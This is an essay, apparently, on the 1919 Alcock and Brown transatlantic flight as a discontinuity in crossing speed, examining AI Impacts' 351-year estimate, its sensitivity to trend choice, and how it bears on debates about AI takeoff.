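# Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight as a discontinuity in transatlantic travel speed

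## Crossing the Atlantic by ship and by air, 1841 to June 1919

On 14 and 15 June 1919, the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, from Newfoundland to Ireland, in a converted bomber. They averaged about 106 knots (122 mph), while the fastest ocean liner had averaged 26 knots (30 mph). The increase in speed equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*.

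AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, researches the future of artificial intelligence. People who study AI disagree about whether its abilities will at some point leap ahead, so the group looked at the history of other technologies to see how common such leaps are and what circumstances produce them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects the results for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The group calls a leap a discontinuity, meaning abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. The 1919 flight is one of only ten events on its list that are both large (at least 100 years) and robust, meaning that the researchers judged them to be clear breaks from a well-formed trend.

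The disagreement about AI is mostly about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts even a very short takeoff as continuous if ability grows without sudden jumps. A jump would matter because it might give whoever made it a decisive advantage over everybody else. This is one of the scenarios in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can).

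### The liners

Before 1919 ships held the transatlantic speed record, and for most of a century the record holders were passenger steamers competing for the Blue Riband, the unofficial title of the liner with the highest average speed in regular Atlantic service. Historians later compiled the list of holders from company archives and press reports. They compared average speeds because ships took routes of different lengths, and they kept separate records for each direction because westbound ships have the Gulf Stream and the prevailing weather against them.

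In August 1841 *Britannia*, a wooden paddle steamer of the Cunard Line, averaged 10.98 knots from Halifax, Nova Scotia, to Liverpool, a passage of nearly ten days. In April 1884 *Oregon* crossed from Queenstown, Ireland, to Sandy Hook, just outside New York, at 18.56 knots. Cunard's *Mauretania* crossed westward in 4 days, 10 hours and 51 minutes in September 1909, at 26.06 knots. No other ship beat that speed until the German liner *Bremen* in July 1929, though *Mauretania* crossed eastbound at 26.25 knots in 1924.

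Between 1841 and 1909, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by ship rose by about fifteen knots. It rose in small steps, even as shipbuilders went from wood to iron to steel, and from paddle wheels to propellers and finally to steam turbines. *Oregon* made the biggest westbound gain, about a knot and a half. AI Impacts counts this as ten years of progress, which makes *Oregon* the only ship in that period to reach the group's minimum for a discontinuity worth noting.

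The companies had commercial reasons to want the title. William Pearce, the shipbuilder behind *Oregon*, believed that a ship with the most powerful machinery its hull could hold, carrying only passengers and light freight, would attract more customers and spend less time in port. Governments also contributed money because they wanted fast mail and ships that their navies could convert in wartime. British prestige became another motive after German liners took the record in the late 1890s. The British government lent Cunard £2.5 million at low interest and paid it £150,000 a year for *Mauretania* and its sister ship *Lusitania*, on condition that the navy could turn both into armed cruisers.

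Speed was expensive, though. Pearce's ships burned too much coal to be profitable, and the German record-holder *Deutschland* vibrated so badly that it lost part of its stern in 1902. The White Star Line stopped competing on speed and built larger, slower, more comfortable ships, and Cunard did the same with its next big liner after *Mauretania*. By 1919 the record had stood for ten years, partly because of the war and probably also because few companies were willing to pay for another knot of speed.

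### The *Daily Mail* prize

In the first years of powered flight, aircraft played no part in transatlantic travel. In 1903 they flew a few hundred feet at a time, and Grace (2020) points out that they needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic nonstop. In April 1913, when this still seemed out of reach, the London newspaper the *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 to the first aviator to fly from anywhere in the United States, Canada or Newfoundland to anywhere in Great Britain or Ireland within 72 continuous hours.

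The newspaper was paying for getting across at all, and its time limit was not very demanding. The distance from Newfoundland to Ireland is about 1,680 nautical miles, so an aviator who used all 72 hours would have averaged about 23 knots, slower than *Mauretania*.

Its owner, Lord Northcliffe, had already offered prizes for crossing the English Channel and for flying from London to Manchester. In *Flying the Atlantic in Sixteen Hours*, Brown (1920) credited these competitions with advancing British aviation before the war but doubted that they made economic sense. He wrote that each firm entering an aircraft for the Atlantic prize generally spent far more than the prize was worth, and that he would rather have seen the money go straight to research.

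The war suspended the competition in 1914, but it also turned flying from a dangerous hobby into an industry. By the time the *Daily Mail* reopened the contest after the armistice of November 1918, several British manufacturers had aircraft that could plausibly make the distance. Vickers had the Vimy, a twin-engined bomber, which Alcock, a wartime bomber pilot, was to fly. Brown had studied air navigation as a prisoner of war and got the job of navigator after a chance visit to the Vickers works. The two men travelled to Newfoundland by sea on the *Mauretania*, and their aircraft followed by freighter.

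Three other teams were in Newfoundland. Two made their attempts on 18 May, despite poor weather, because they had heard that an American flying boat had reached the Azores and wanted a British crew to be first across. Harry Hawker and Kenneth Mackenzie-Grieve, in a single-engined Sopwith, got about half-way before engine trouble forced them down in the sea, where a steamer picked them up. Frederick Raynham and C. W. F. Morgan crashed their heavily loaded Martinsyde on take-off. The third team, from the bomber manufacturer Handley Page, was still testing its aircraft when the Vimy left in June. With so many teams nearly ready, somebody would probably have flown across the ocean within a year or so even if Alcock and Brown had failed.

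### Sixteen hours in a Vickers Vimy

The Vimy was a standard model apart from its load. Vickers had removed the bomb racks and used the weight saved for extra petrol tanks. One tank filled the observer's cockpit in the nose, so Alcock and Brown sat side by side in the pilot's cockpit. The tanks held about 865 gallons (Brown says 870). Finding a take-off site took longer than assembling the aircraft. The fully loaded Vimy might need 500 yards of clear ground, so the party rented five adjoining fields and hired thirty labourers to blast boulders and level walls. They then found a sticky deposit in the fuel they had brought from England and replaced that fuel with pure petrol.

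Alcock and Brown left on the afternoon of 14 June, into gusts of up to 45 knots, and nearly hit the ground while climbing. About an hour after they crossed the coast, the small propeller that drove the wireless generator snapped off, and they could send no more messages. Soon after six o'clock, a length of exhaust pipe on the starboard engine split, turned white-hot and blew away. Three cylinders then exhausted straight into the air, and a flame reached one of the bracing wires.

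Fog and cloud hid the sea and sky for most of the evening. Brown could seldom use his sextant, so he relied on dead reckoning, working out their position from compass course, estimated speed and elapsed time. He underestimated how far they had flown because the wind did not drop as forecast. At 12:25 in the morning he found two stars through a gap in the clouds and fixed their position. They had covered 850 nautical miles, a little over half the crossing.

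The worst moment came at about ten past three, when the Vimy entered a bank of cloud so thick that the men could not see their own wing tips. With no horizon to steer by and the airspeed meter apparently jammed, Alcock could not tell which way was level. The aircraft stalled and began to spin somewhere below 4,000 feet. It dropped out of the cloud steeply tilted, less than a hundred feet above the water, and Alcock levelled it at about fifty feet, facing back towards America.

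After sunrise they climbed through rain, snow and hail. Snow covered the glass of a fuel gauge mounted on a strut, so Brown climbed out of the cockpit several times and knelt on top of the fuselage to wipe it clean. He says this involved scarcely any danger. He does not describe walking out along the wings to clear ice from the engines, although that is a popular version of the story. Frozen sleet jammed the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, for about an hour. During the descent the starboard engine began to misfire, but it recovered after Alcock throttled it back for a while.

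Alcock and Brown crossed the Irish coast at 8:25 and landed 15 minutes later near Clifden, in County Galway. They had mistaken a bog for a smooth green field, and the Vimy tipped onto its nose, but neither man was hurt. The tanks still held enough petrol for ten more hours of flying.

The flight took 15 hours and 57 minutes from coast to coast. Brown gives the straight-line distance as 1,680 nautical miles and the average speed as 105 to 106 knots, in line with the figure AI Impacts uses. Other accounts give the same time but a slightly shorter distance of 1,890 miles (about 1,640 nautical miles). They put the average speed at 115 miles an hour, or 100 knots, though their distance and time imply closer to 103 knots. By either account, the Vimy was about four times as fast as *Mauretania*.

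The wind makes a bigger difference than the choice of distance. Brown put the speed down largely to "a strong following wind", which he recorded at 35 knots near the start and 30 near the end, when it was no longer directly behind them. Subtracting 30 knots from the average leaves about 75, still nearly three times the liner's speed. On the other hand, Alcock was hardly trying for a speed record, since he kept the engines between half and three-quarter throttle to spare them.

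### Why NC-4 set no record

Three aircraft crossed the Atlantic within about ten weeks in 1919. In May, the crew of the US Navy's flying boat NC-4 became the first people to fly across the ocean, which they did in stages. The Vimy followed in June and the British airship R34 in July.

The Navy had ordered the NC boats during the war to hunt submarines, and wanted them to reach Europe under their own power. Three set out from Rockaway, New York, on 8 May, with more than fifty ships stationed along the route to guide them and pick up survivors. *H-030-2*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's account, mostly describes breakdowns. NC-4 came down in the open ocean with engine trouble on the first day and stopped again at Halifax for repairs. On the long leg from Newfoundland to the Azores, the other two boats landed on the sea in fog and were too badly damaged to fly on. NC-4 reached the islands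 on 17 May, turned back from its first attempt to leave, and got to Lisbon on 27 May and Plymouth, England, on 31 May. The usual summary is 23 days with six stops, though the Navy's account describes at least seven.

NC-4 flew the leg to the Azores, about 1,200 nautical miles, in about 15 hours. That is roughly 80 knots, three times the speed of a liner. But a crossing record also counts the hours on the water. NC-4 took 10 days and 22 hours to get from Newfoundland to Lisbon, and by the Naval History and Heritage Command's count it spent just 26 hours and 46 minutes of that flying. The *Daily Mail* contest, which the Navy had not entered, allowed 72 hours. The American's *First Transatlantic Plane NC 4* gives the whole route as 3,936 nautical miles. NC-4 took 23 days to cover it, an average of about 7 knots, which was slower than *Britannia* in 1841.

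## How AI Impacts measured the jump, 2015 to 2020

AI Impacts tracks the fastest average speed at which anyone had crossed the Atlantic by a given date. NC-4 was too slow to set a record, so the record passes directly from *Mauretania* to the Vimy. Several people contributed to the wider project from 2015 on, using somewhat different methods until the group tried to make them consistent in 2019. AI Impacts published the Atlantic case that December and last updated it in April 2020.

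### The crossing records

AI Impacts counted a crossing if the vehicle carried a living person or very probably could have, though every record holder did have someone aboard. This rule excludes ballistic missiles, which the group tracks separately as a way of delivering military payloads. The group used the route each traveller actually took and did not estimate how much faster a better route would have been.

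AI Impacts began its search for discontinuities with Columbus, whose voyages are the earliest with fairly detailed descriptions. For the trend before him, it had only rough figures for Viking ships and for drifting across the ocean.

The fastest crossings AI Impacts found between Columbus and 1841 come from Slavevoyages.org, a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages. AI Impacts picked out the voyages that might have been fastest and calculated their speeds from their durations and the distances between the recorded ports. Only three set records, and all three were far faster than the other voyages. AI Impacts suspects that they are errors, or that these ships or their circumstances were unusual. If the speeds were real, ships outside the slave trade had probably gone even faster, but AI Impacts had no data on them. It therefore measured no discontinuities in this period. It kept the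 three voyages in the long-run trend, and says that replacing them with slower, more believable ones does not seem to affect whether the later discontinuities exist.

The sailing packets, which carried mail and passengers on a schedule, are among the ships missing from those years. Royal Museums Greenwich (2018) gives 21 days as their fastest passage from New York to Liverpool between 1818 and 1832. Over roughly 3,000 nautical miles, that is about 6 knots, only slightly faster than Columbus in 1493, so adding the packets would probably not change much.

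The records are much denser from 1841 to 1909. AI Impacts took them all from Wikipedia's page on the Blue Riband and built a trend with 56 entries. The trend combines eastbound and westbound crossings, so it starts with *Britannia* going east and ends with *Mauretania* going west. Because companies wanted the title, the group thinks this part of the data is relatively accurate and complete for passenger steamers. It cannot be sure that no other kind of vessel went faster, though *Shipping Wonders of the World* reports that American sailing packets of the 1840s could not match the steamers' sustained speed or average passage.

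Aircraft set all the records from 1919 onward. AI Impacts collected these records from various places and stopped when moderate searching turned up nothing new. It was most worried about missing a record just before an apparent jump, since that would make steady progress look sudden. For example, the data has a fifteen-year gap before Concorde's 1973 crossing. To test whether a record missing from that gap would matter, the researchers took the fastest subsonic crossing, made in 1979 by an aircraft from 1965, and supposed that somebody had flown equally fast in 1965. Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead of the trend.

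AI Impacts did not verify any of this data. It also warns that the whole project probably contains many minor errors, judging by how many it had already found and corrected. With that caveat, it found seven discontinuities of at least ten years:

| Year | Crossing | Speed (knots) | Size (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon*, steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
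| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's Vimy | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Fw 200 Condor, airliner | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, airliner | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde, supersonic airliner | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71, military reconnaissance aircraft | 1,569 | 21 |

Alcock and Brown's gain in speed was much smaller than Concorde's in knots, but it equaled more years of progress at the previous rate because ocean liners had been improving so slowly.

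### Turning knots into years

The calculation is simple, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes it. Take the gain over the previous record, divide it by the past rate of progress, and subtract the years that have gone by since that record:

size in years = (new record − previous record) ÷ past rate − years since previous record

The subtraction removes overdue progress, so if a record stood still for a century and then caught up with its past trend all at once, the method would find no discontinuity. This matters for the 1919 flight because liner speeds had not improved for a long time before it.

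Finding the past rate takes more judgment, because a researcher has to decide when the current trend began and whether it is linear (growing by a fixed amount each year) or exponential (growing by a fixed percentage each year). AI Impacts then takes the average rate between the first and last records in that trend, rather than fitting a line through all the points.

The trend used for the flight runs from *Britannia*'s 10.98 knots in August 1841 to *Mauretania*'s 26.06 knots in September 1909, a gain of 15.08 knots in 68.1 years, or 0.221 knots a year. The Vimy flew at 106 knots, 79.94 knots faster than *Mauretania*, a gain that would have taken 361 years at the liners' rate. Subtracting the 9.7 years since *Mauretania*'s record leaves a jump of 351 years.

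An exponential trend gives a very different answer. Going from 10.98 to 26.06 knots in 68.1 years requires growth of just under 1.3 per cent a year, which doubles the speed about every 55 years. The Vimy was about four times as fast as *Mauretania*, which is roughly two doublings, or 111 years of growth. Subtracting the same 9.7 years leaves a discontinuity of 101 years, barely enough to count as large.

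AI Impacts' spreadsheet gives the exponential trend a weight of 0.35 and the linear trend 0.65, for a weighted average of 264 years (227 if the average is geometric). The published figure of 351 years comes from the linear trend alone, apparently because the group publishes the result from whichever trend has more than half the weight. Columbus's 1,465 years, for instance, comes from an exponential trend with a weight of 0.51.

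Giving somewhat more weight to the exponential trend would probably have changed the headline figure from 351 years to 101. The liner records don't clearly show which weighting was right. In August 1856 the record was 14.15 knots, close to the 14.3 that a straight line from 1841 to 1909 predicts and well above the exponential trend's 13.3. But *Oregon*'s 18.56 knots in 1884 is much closer to the exponential trend's 18.9 than to the straight line's 20.4. The steamer *Asia*, built in 1850, also fits the exponential trend slightly better, at the 12.12 knots that Shipping Wonders of the World gives for it. AI Impacts' guidance is to lean towards an exponential trend in ambiguous cases and to use a linear one when the curve does not bend upwards. A researcher could reasonably choose either trend, and 351 years is the higher of the two results.

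The size of the jump also depends on where the trend starts. AI Impacts starts a new trend when progress has clearly become faster, which normally takes two surprising records in a row. If it had instead drawn a straight line from Columbus's second voyage to *Mauretania*, the flight would have equaled about 1,600 years of progress, because sailing ships improved so little in the first three centuries. Starting with *Oregon* in 1884, when the liners were gaining speed a little faster than their long-run average, brings the linear result down to about 260 years and the exponential one to about 96.

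The same rule explains why the later aircraft have small numbers in the table. In 1938 the Condor beat the previous record by almost 36 knots, a gain that would have taken about 160 years at the liners' rate. But by then two earlier flights, at 106 knots in 1919 and 138 knots in 1937, had set a faster trend, and the Condor was only 19 years ahead of it.

### How fast was the Vimy?

AI Impacts did not publish a range for the flight's speed, but its formula is easy to run with other inputs. The table below lists results for the top of Brown's range, which AI Impacts used, and then for the two lower speeds that other accounts give or imply. The last row removes the effect of the tailwind.

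| Average speed of the flight | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| 106 knots | 351 years | 101 years |
| 103 knots | 338 years | 99 years |
| 100 knots | 324 years | 96 years |
| 75 knots (without the wind) | 211 years | 74 years |

The disagreement between the accounts hardly affects the linear result. On the exponential trend, however, the flight had to average about 104.8 knots to count as a large jump, one of at least 100 years, so a difference of two knots determines whether it qualifies. This classification shouldn't be given too much weight, because the 100-year cutoff is arbitrary and a jump of 96 years is about as surprising as one of 101.

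The wind is a better reason to doubt the published figure. A following wind of 30 knots adds about 30 knots to an aircraft's speed over the ground, but much less to a steamer's. AI Impacts was right to include the wind's effect, because it was measuring how fast people had crossed. For comparing the machines themselves, 211 years is a fairer linear estimate than 351, though even that understates the aircraft's advantage over *Mauretania*, because Alcock was holding his engines back.

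The other obvious worry is that somebody crossed faster than *Mauretania* shortly before Alcock and Brown, and AI Impacts never found out. Such a crossing would shrink the jump in two ways, by raising the record that the Vimy had to beat and by making the earlier trend steeper. On the linear trend, it would need an average of about 53 knots to bring the jump below 100 years. This is twice *Mauretania*'s speed, and probably only another aircraft could have reached it. On the exponential trend about 30 knots would be enough, which is much less far-fetched, since an airship crossed at almost exactly that speed three weeks after Alcock and Brown.

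### If R34 had gone first

The airship, R34, was 643 feet long and had five engines. It left East Fortune in Scotland on 2 July 1919 with 30 people aboard and landed at Mineola, on Long Island, on 6 July. Its voyage home, from 10 to 13 July, made it the first aircraft to cross the Atlantic in both directions. Neither crossing set a speed record because the Vimy had already gone much faster. R34 could easily have crossed before the Vimy, though, since bad weather or another fault in the Vimy might have delayed Alcock and Brown by a month.

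R34's outward voyage was slow, averaging 28.9 knots. This Day in Aviation, using the records of the international air sports federation, gives a distance of 5,797 kilometres (3,130 nautical miles) and a time of 108 hours and 12 minutes. FAAOA's *On this day 13 July 1919* (2014) gives the same time and 3,130 "miles", which agrees if the miles are nautical. Wind was part of the cause. *The Log of H.M.A. R34*, which the senior air officer Edward Maitland kept on board, shows the airship off Nova Scotia in the early hours of 5 July, flying at 36 knots through the air but making no progress over the ground. The log also records that R34 reached Mineola with fuel for only two more hours at full speed.

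The average for the whole route includes the long coastal stretch from Newfoundland to New York, where R34 met that wind. The ocean crossing from the north of Ireland to Newfoundland took 59 hours over a shortest distance of roughly 1,770 nautical miles, or about 30 knots. R34's airspeed was often just under 40 knots because the crew rested engines to save fuel, so even a well-run westward crossing would not have been much faster than a liner.

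R34's return flight was faster, with a tailwind for much of the way. At one point on the first day, the airship was making 72 knots over the ground with one engine stopped. This Day in Aviation gives a distance of 6,138 kilometres. The flight took 75 hours and 3 minutes (the site gives 73 hours in one place, but FAAOA also gives 75), so the average speed was 44.2 knots.

If R34 had made only its outward crossing before the Vimy took off, its speed of 28.9 knots would have beaten *Mauretania*'s record by about three knots. After allowing for the ten years since the liner's record, this would have been about three years ahead of the linear trend, too little for AI Impacts to list. Alcock and Brown's flight would have been a discontinuity of about 334 years on the linear trend, or 104 on the exponential. The exponential figure is slightly higher than before because the formula subtracts the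 time since the previous record, which R34 would have shortened.

It would have made much more difference if R34 had also returned before the Vimy flew. That 44.2-knot crossing would have been a moderate discontinuity of its own, at about 66 years on the linear trend. The Vimy's discontinuity would have shrunk to about 145 years, which is still large, or to 49 years on the exponential trend, which is only moderate. The machines and their speeds would have been the same. Changing the timing of the crossings by a few weeks is enough to more than halve the measured jump, which is a good reason not to read 351 years as a precise measurement of anything about aircraft.

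### Why Columbus's 1,465 years did not count

Columbus's second voyage has by far the biggest number in the table, but AI Impacts does not count it as a robust discontinuity. That label depends on a researcher's judgment as well as a calculation. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, nobody should be confident in a prediction of the next point, so a miss is not very surprising.

The trend before Columbus's second voyage has two points, an estimate of 2.7 knots for the year 999 and his first voyage, at 3.3 knots in 1492. This implies progress of about half a knot in five centuries, so almost any improvement looks enormous by comparison. The second voyage, at 5.8 knots, was 2.5 knots faster than the first. AI Impacts thinks this had little to do with technology. The crew had made the crossing before, and this time they were trying to reach a place they knew was there. Crossing times also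 vary a good deal by chance, so if people had been making the trip for longer, the first voyage would probably not have been a record.

The 56 entries before Alcock and Brown's flight cover 68 years, and in that time the liners never made a jump worth more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate. The straight line and the exponential curve give different sizes for the break, but both predict a speed below 30 knots for 1919. The Vimy flew at more than three times that speed. This is a stronger argument than the 351-year figure because it doesn't depend on which curve is right or on an error of a few knots.

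Of the six jumps, AI Impacts judged only the 1919 flight to be a robust discontinuity in the passenger record. The researchers thought *Oregon*'s jump was small compared with the trend and perhaps within the noise. The Condor and the Constellation had only two or three earlier flights to be compared with. Concorde and the SR-71 came closer to qualifying because their jumps were surprising, but the series before them was short and patchy.

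AI Impacts' page has two small errors that could confuse readers checking these numbers. The table gives 351 years for the flight, but the discussion below it gives 352. The second figure may come from dating the flight to the start of 1919 instead of mid-June, which gives 351.9. The discussion also calls the flight the largest discontinuity the group noted, although the table lists one about four times as large for Columbus's second voyage.

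## Why the record jumped while aircraft improved steadily

By June 1919 aeroplanes had been getting faster for more than fifteen years, but none of that progress had shown up in the Atlantic record. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the jump by this delay. An aeroplane could not compete with the liners until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, however fast it was. When range finally reached that threshold, years of gains in speed reached the record in a single flight. (Alcock and Brown actually flew about 1,900 miles, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact distance.)

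To check this, Grace asks what would have happened if the first aeroplane had been able to cross. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, or 26 knots, the same as *Mauretania*'s average in 1909. A crossing at that speed in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Even that overstates the lead, because it compares the Flyer's top speed on a short hop with a liner's average over thousands of miles. Grace thinks the Flyer was probably not ahead at all on a like-for-like comparison.

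### What each year of waiting added

A simple model shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that aeroplane speeds rose in a straight line from the Flyer's 26 knots in December 1903 to the Vimy's 106 knots in June 1919. That is about 5 knots a year, while the liners were gaining 0.22. Aeroplanes would have pulled almost 5 knots further ahead every year, and the liners needed about 22 years to gain that much. So each year of waiting for range added roughly 22 years to the eventual jump:

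size of jump in years ≈ 6 + 22 × years of waiting since 1903

If aeroplanes had been able to cross the Atlantic by the start of 1908, the jump in the model would have been just under 100 years, which would count as moderate. The model gives about 240 years for mid-1914 and about 350 for June 1919. The last figure was bound to be close to AI Impacts' 351 years because the Vimy's own speed sets the slope of the line. In the model, a large jump doesn't require a large improvement in any single year. Aeroplanes only have to improve faster than ships while something prevents them from crossing. The delay matters less on the exponential trend, where each year of waiting adds about six years to the jump on average.

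### Speed and distance before 1919

Aircraft got faster fairly steadily. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which covers official records from 1903 to 1976, the only jump worth more than ten years of progress came in 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, was 19 years ahead of the trend. Until then the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year. The biggest step before the First World War came in July 1910, when Léon Morane raised the record from 48 to 66 mph, which was only about two and a half years of progress when calculated the same way.

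In September 1913, Maurice Prévost reached 127 mph (110 knots) in a Deperdussin racer, slightly faster than the Vimy's average across the Atlantic six years later. But he was flying a light machine over a short course. The official airspeed records are a poor guide to how fast an aeroplane could go while carrying enough fuel to cross an ocean, and long-distance flights are a better one.

Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history, gives the distance and time of Henri Farman's long flight in November 1909. FAI's *Powered Aeroplanes*, a list of records ratified by the international air sports federation, includes Maurice Tabuteau's 585-kilometre flight in 1910. The table combines these with other record flights of the period.

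| Date | Pilot | Distance (miles) | Average speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1905 | Wright | 24 | 32 |
| November 1909 | Farman | 146 | 29 |
| December 1910 | Tabuteau | 363 | 40 |
| September 1912 | Fourny | 628 | 41 |
| June 1914 | Landmann | 1,181 | 47 |
| June 1919 | Alcock and Brown | about 1,900 | 106 (75 without the wind) |

The earlier pilots flew closed courses, where the wind mostly cancels out, so the fairest comparison with their speeds is the Vimy's 75 knots.

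Distance grew much faster than speed. Between Farman's flight and Werner Landmann's, the distance record increased eightfold in less than five years, doubling about every eighteen months. The growth was uneven. The FAI-ratified record of October 1913, Auguste Seguin's 1,021 kilometres (635 miles), was only seven miles longer than Fourny's flight a year earlier. By the following June, Landmann had nearly doubled it.

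These flights allow a check on the model that doesn't rely on the Wright Flyer. An Atlantic crossing in June 1914 at Landmann's 47 knots would have been a jump of about 90 years on the linear trend. The Vimy's jump was 211 years without its tailwind. The five-year wait therefore more than doubled the jump, adding about 24 years for each year that passed. This is close to the model's 22, but the match is partly luck because the model includes the tailwind.

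The war probably made the jump bigger. If the distance record had kept doubling every eighteen months, an aeroplane would have had the range to cross the Atlantic by about the middle of 1915. Instead, the contest stopped for more than four years while manufacturers built faster and more powerful aircraft. Without the war, those aircraft might have taken longer to develop, and the first crossing would probably have been slower.

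### The missile of 1957

The speed record for sending a weapon across the Atlantic jumped in a similar way in August 1957, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) gives the missile's average speed as roughly 10,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for the aircraft that held the previous record. It puts the size of the jump at about 500 years.

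The missile also had to reach a minimum range before its speed counted, but it needed speed to reach that range. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so its range depends on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. On a flat, airless Earth, the range would increase with the square of that speed. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. AI Impacts also calculated that the R-7's horizontal speed would have had to be as low as 2,314 knots to keep the jump under 100 years. A missile at that speed would come down within 300 kilometres.

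Any missile that could cross the ocean in 1957 had to break the record by an enormous margin, because aircraft were so much slower. No such requirement applied to aeroplanes in 1919. Speed does help an aeroplane go further. Reinhold Böhm's slow aircraft covered only about 1,350 miles in July 1914, although he stayed up for 24 hours, eight hours longer than Alcock and Brown. But a slow aircraft can compensate by staying up longer, as the airship R34 did when it crossed to Newfoundland at about 30 knots. If a slow aeroplane had crossed a few years earlier, the jump would have been much smaller.

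### Could anyone have predicted the jumps?

Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted the missile's jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and simple physics gave the speed they would need to reach another continent. But this is an argument from hindsight, and she doesn't cite anyone who made the forecast at the time.

The 1919 jump was harder to predict more than a year or so ahead. It could not have been predicted from the liner records, so a forecaster would have had to follow the distance records for aeroplanes. In the summer of 1914, extrapolating those records would have suggested a non-stop crossing in about 1915, at perhaps 50 knots. That forecast would have correctly included a jump in speed, but to only about half the actual speed. In the autumn of 1913, however, the distance record had barely moved for a year and was only a third of the distance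 to Ireland. A doubling time estimated from so few flights is also unreliable.

By the spring of 1919, however, the jump was easy to predict. Anyone who knew the cruising speeds of the aircraft waiting in Newfoundland could have worked out that a successful flight would be far faster than a liner.

### New methods and neglected records

Another explanation AI Impacts suggests is that discontinuities tend to come with fundamental changes in technology. Alcock and Brown's flight fits this pattern, since flying is a more fundamental change than a better steam engine. But people were already flying by 1903, and by Grace's calculation the Wright Flyer would not have caused a jump worth listing even if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. The speed advantage came from the years of ordinary improvement that followed.

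Land speed records are a cleaner test, because a car needs very little range to compete. AI Impacts (2019) found that the record's growth rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year around the time of the first jet-propelled car. But early jet cars produced jumps of only 12 and 13 years of progress, and those appear only if the records are split into several shorter trends. In this case, a new method with no range threshold led to much faster progress but no large jump.

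Nuclear weapons are a better example of the suggestion. They drew on a new source of energy, and AI Impacts measured a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. Even there, as Grace points out, a threshold was involved, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, looks more like the flight. Telegraphs already worked on land, but engineers had to get a cable across the ocean before the technology could affect the record. Four of the ten large, robust events on Grace's list involve speed across the Atlantic, which suggests that the ocean itself is important. This isn't strong evidence, though, because AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps.

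The other suggestion is that jumps happen in metrics that get little attention. AI Impacts says the Atlantic record supports this only weakly. Progress was incremental while shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, and the larger jumps came later, when fewer people seem to have been trying for speed. For example, the captain who set the subsonic record in 1979 apparently did so without much planning.

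Several teams were competing for the *Daily Mail* prize in 1919, but the prize was for getting across the Atlantic at all, and the speed record was a by-product. The Paris Gun's altitude record was also a by-product. The German army built the gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and the shells had to fly high to reach the city. In 1918 they set an altitude record that AI Impacts measured as a 227-year jump.

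More attention to speed would probably not have made the 1919 jump much smaller. Shipbuilders could not have built a 50-knot liner, and faster aeroplanes would have made the jump larger if they still lacked the range to cross any earlier. More attention to range could have made it smaller by getting a slower aeroplane across sooner. The size of the jump seems to depend on whether people are working on the limitation that keeps the new technology from being used, which the suggestion about neglected metrics doesn't capture very well.

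### Tickets and trips round the world

The jump also depends on which crossings count. AI Impacts counts the Vimy's, but paying passengers had to wait much longer. The airship *Hindenburg* began a regular passenger service across the North Atlantic in 1936, and Pan American began one by aeroplane in 1939. *Hindenburg* was about twice as fast as the best liners of its day, so a record of scheduled passenger crossings would probably also contain a large jump. That jump would come seventeen years later and be much smaller, equal to a little over a century of progress on the linear trend. Passenger service took longer to achieve because an airline has to carry a paying load reliably as well as cover the distance.

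For trips round the world, aircraft made less difference. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* dates the change from ships to aircraft to 1931, when the record time for circling the Earth fell by 13 days. This was a jump of 11 years if progress is measured in days saved, or 40.5 years if halving the time always counts as the same amount of progress. Sempere is more confident in this result than in the other jumps in the series, because the data are best between 1870 and 1961.

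The jump was small partly because the record had already been falling by about a day a year, so 13 days was not very far ahead of the trend. Range was probably less of an obstacle too, since an aviator going round the world can land to refuel. Sempere also found no discontinuities in liner crossing times from 1833 to 1952, as expected if the range explanation is right, since that record excludes aircraft.

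### Faster progress after 1919

The Atlantic record also rose faster after the flight. The next record in AI Impacts' data is a 1937 flight at 138 knots, an average gain of about 1.8 knots a year since 1919, compared with 0.22 knots a year when liners held the record. This also follows from Grace's explanation, because once aeroplanes could cross, their improvements counted towards the record.

Gains in aircraft speed affected the transatlantic record less than they might have. Between 1920 and 1934, the official airspeed record rose from 171 to 440 mph, or about 16 knots a year. But transatlantic aviators were often more interested in distance than speed. When Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris in 1927, he went almost twice as far as Alcock and Brown but averaged only about 94 knots, slower than their Vimy.

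Discontinuities often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. For transatlantic speed, a forecaster who accepted the new record in 1919 but expected progress to continue at the liners' rate would have predicted 110 knots for 1937, 28 knots too low.

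## The flight in arguments about AI takeoff, 2018 to 2026

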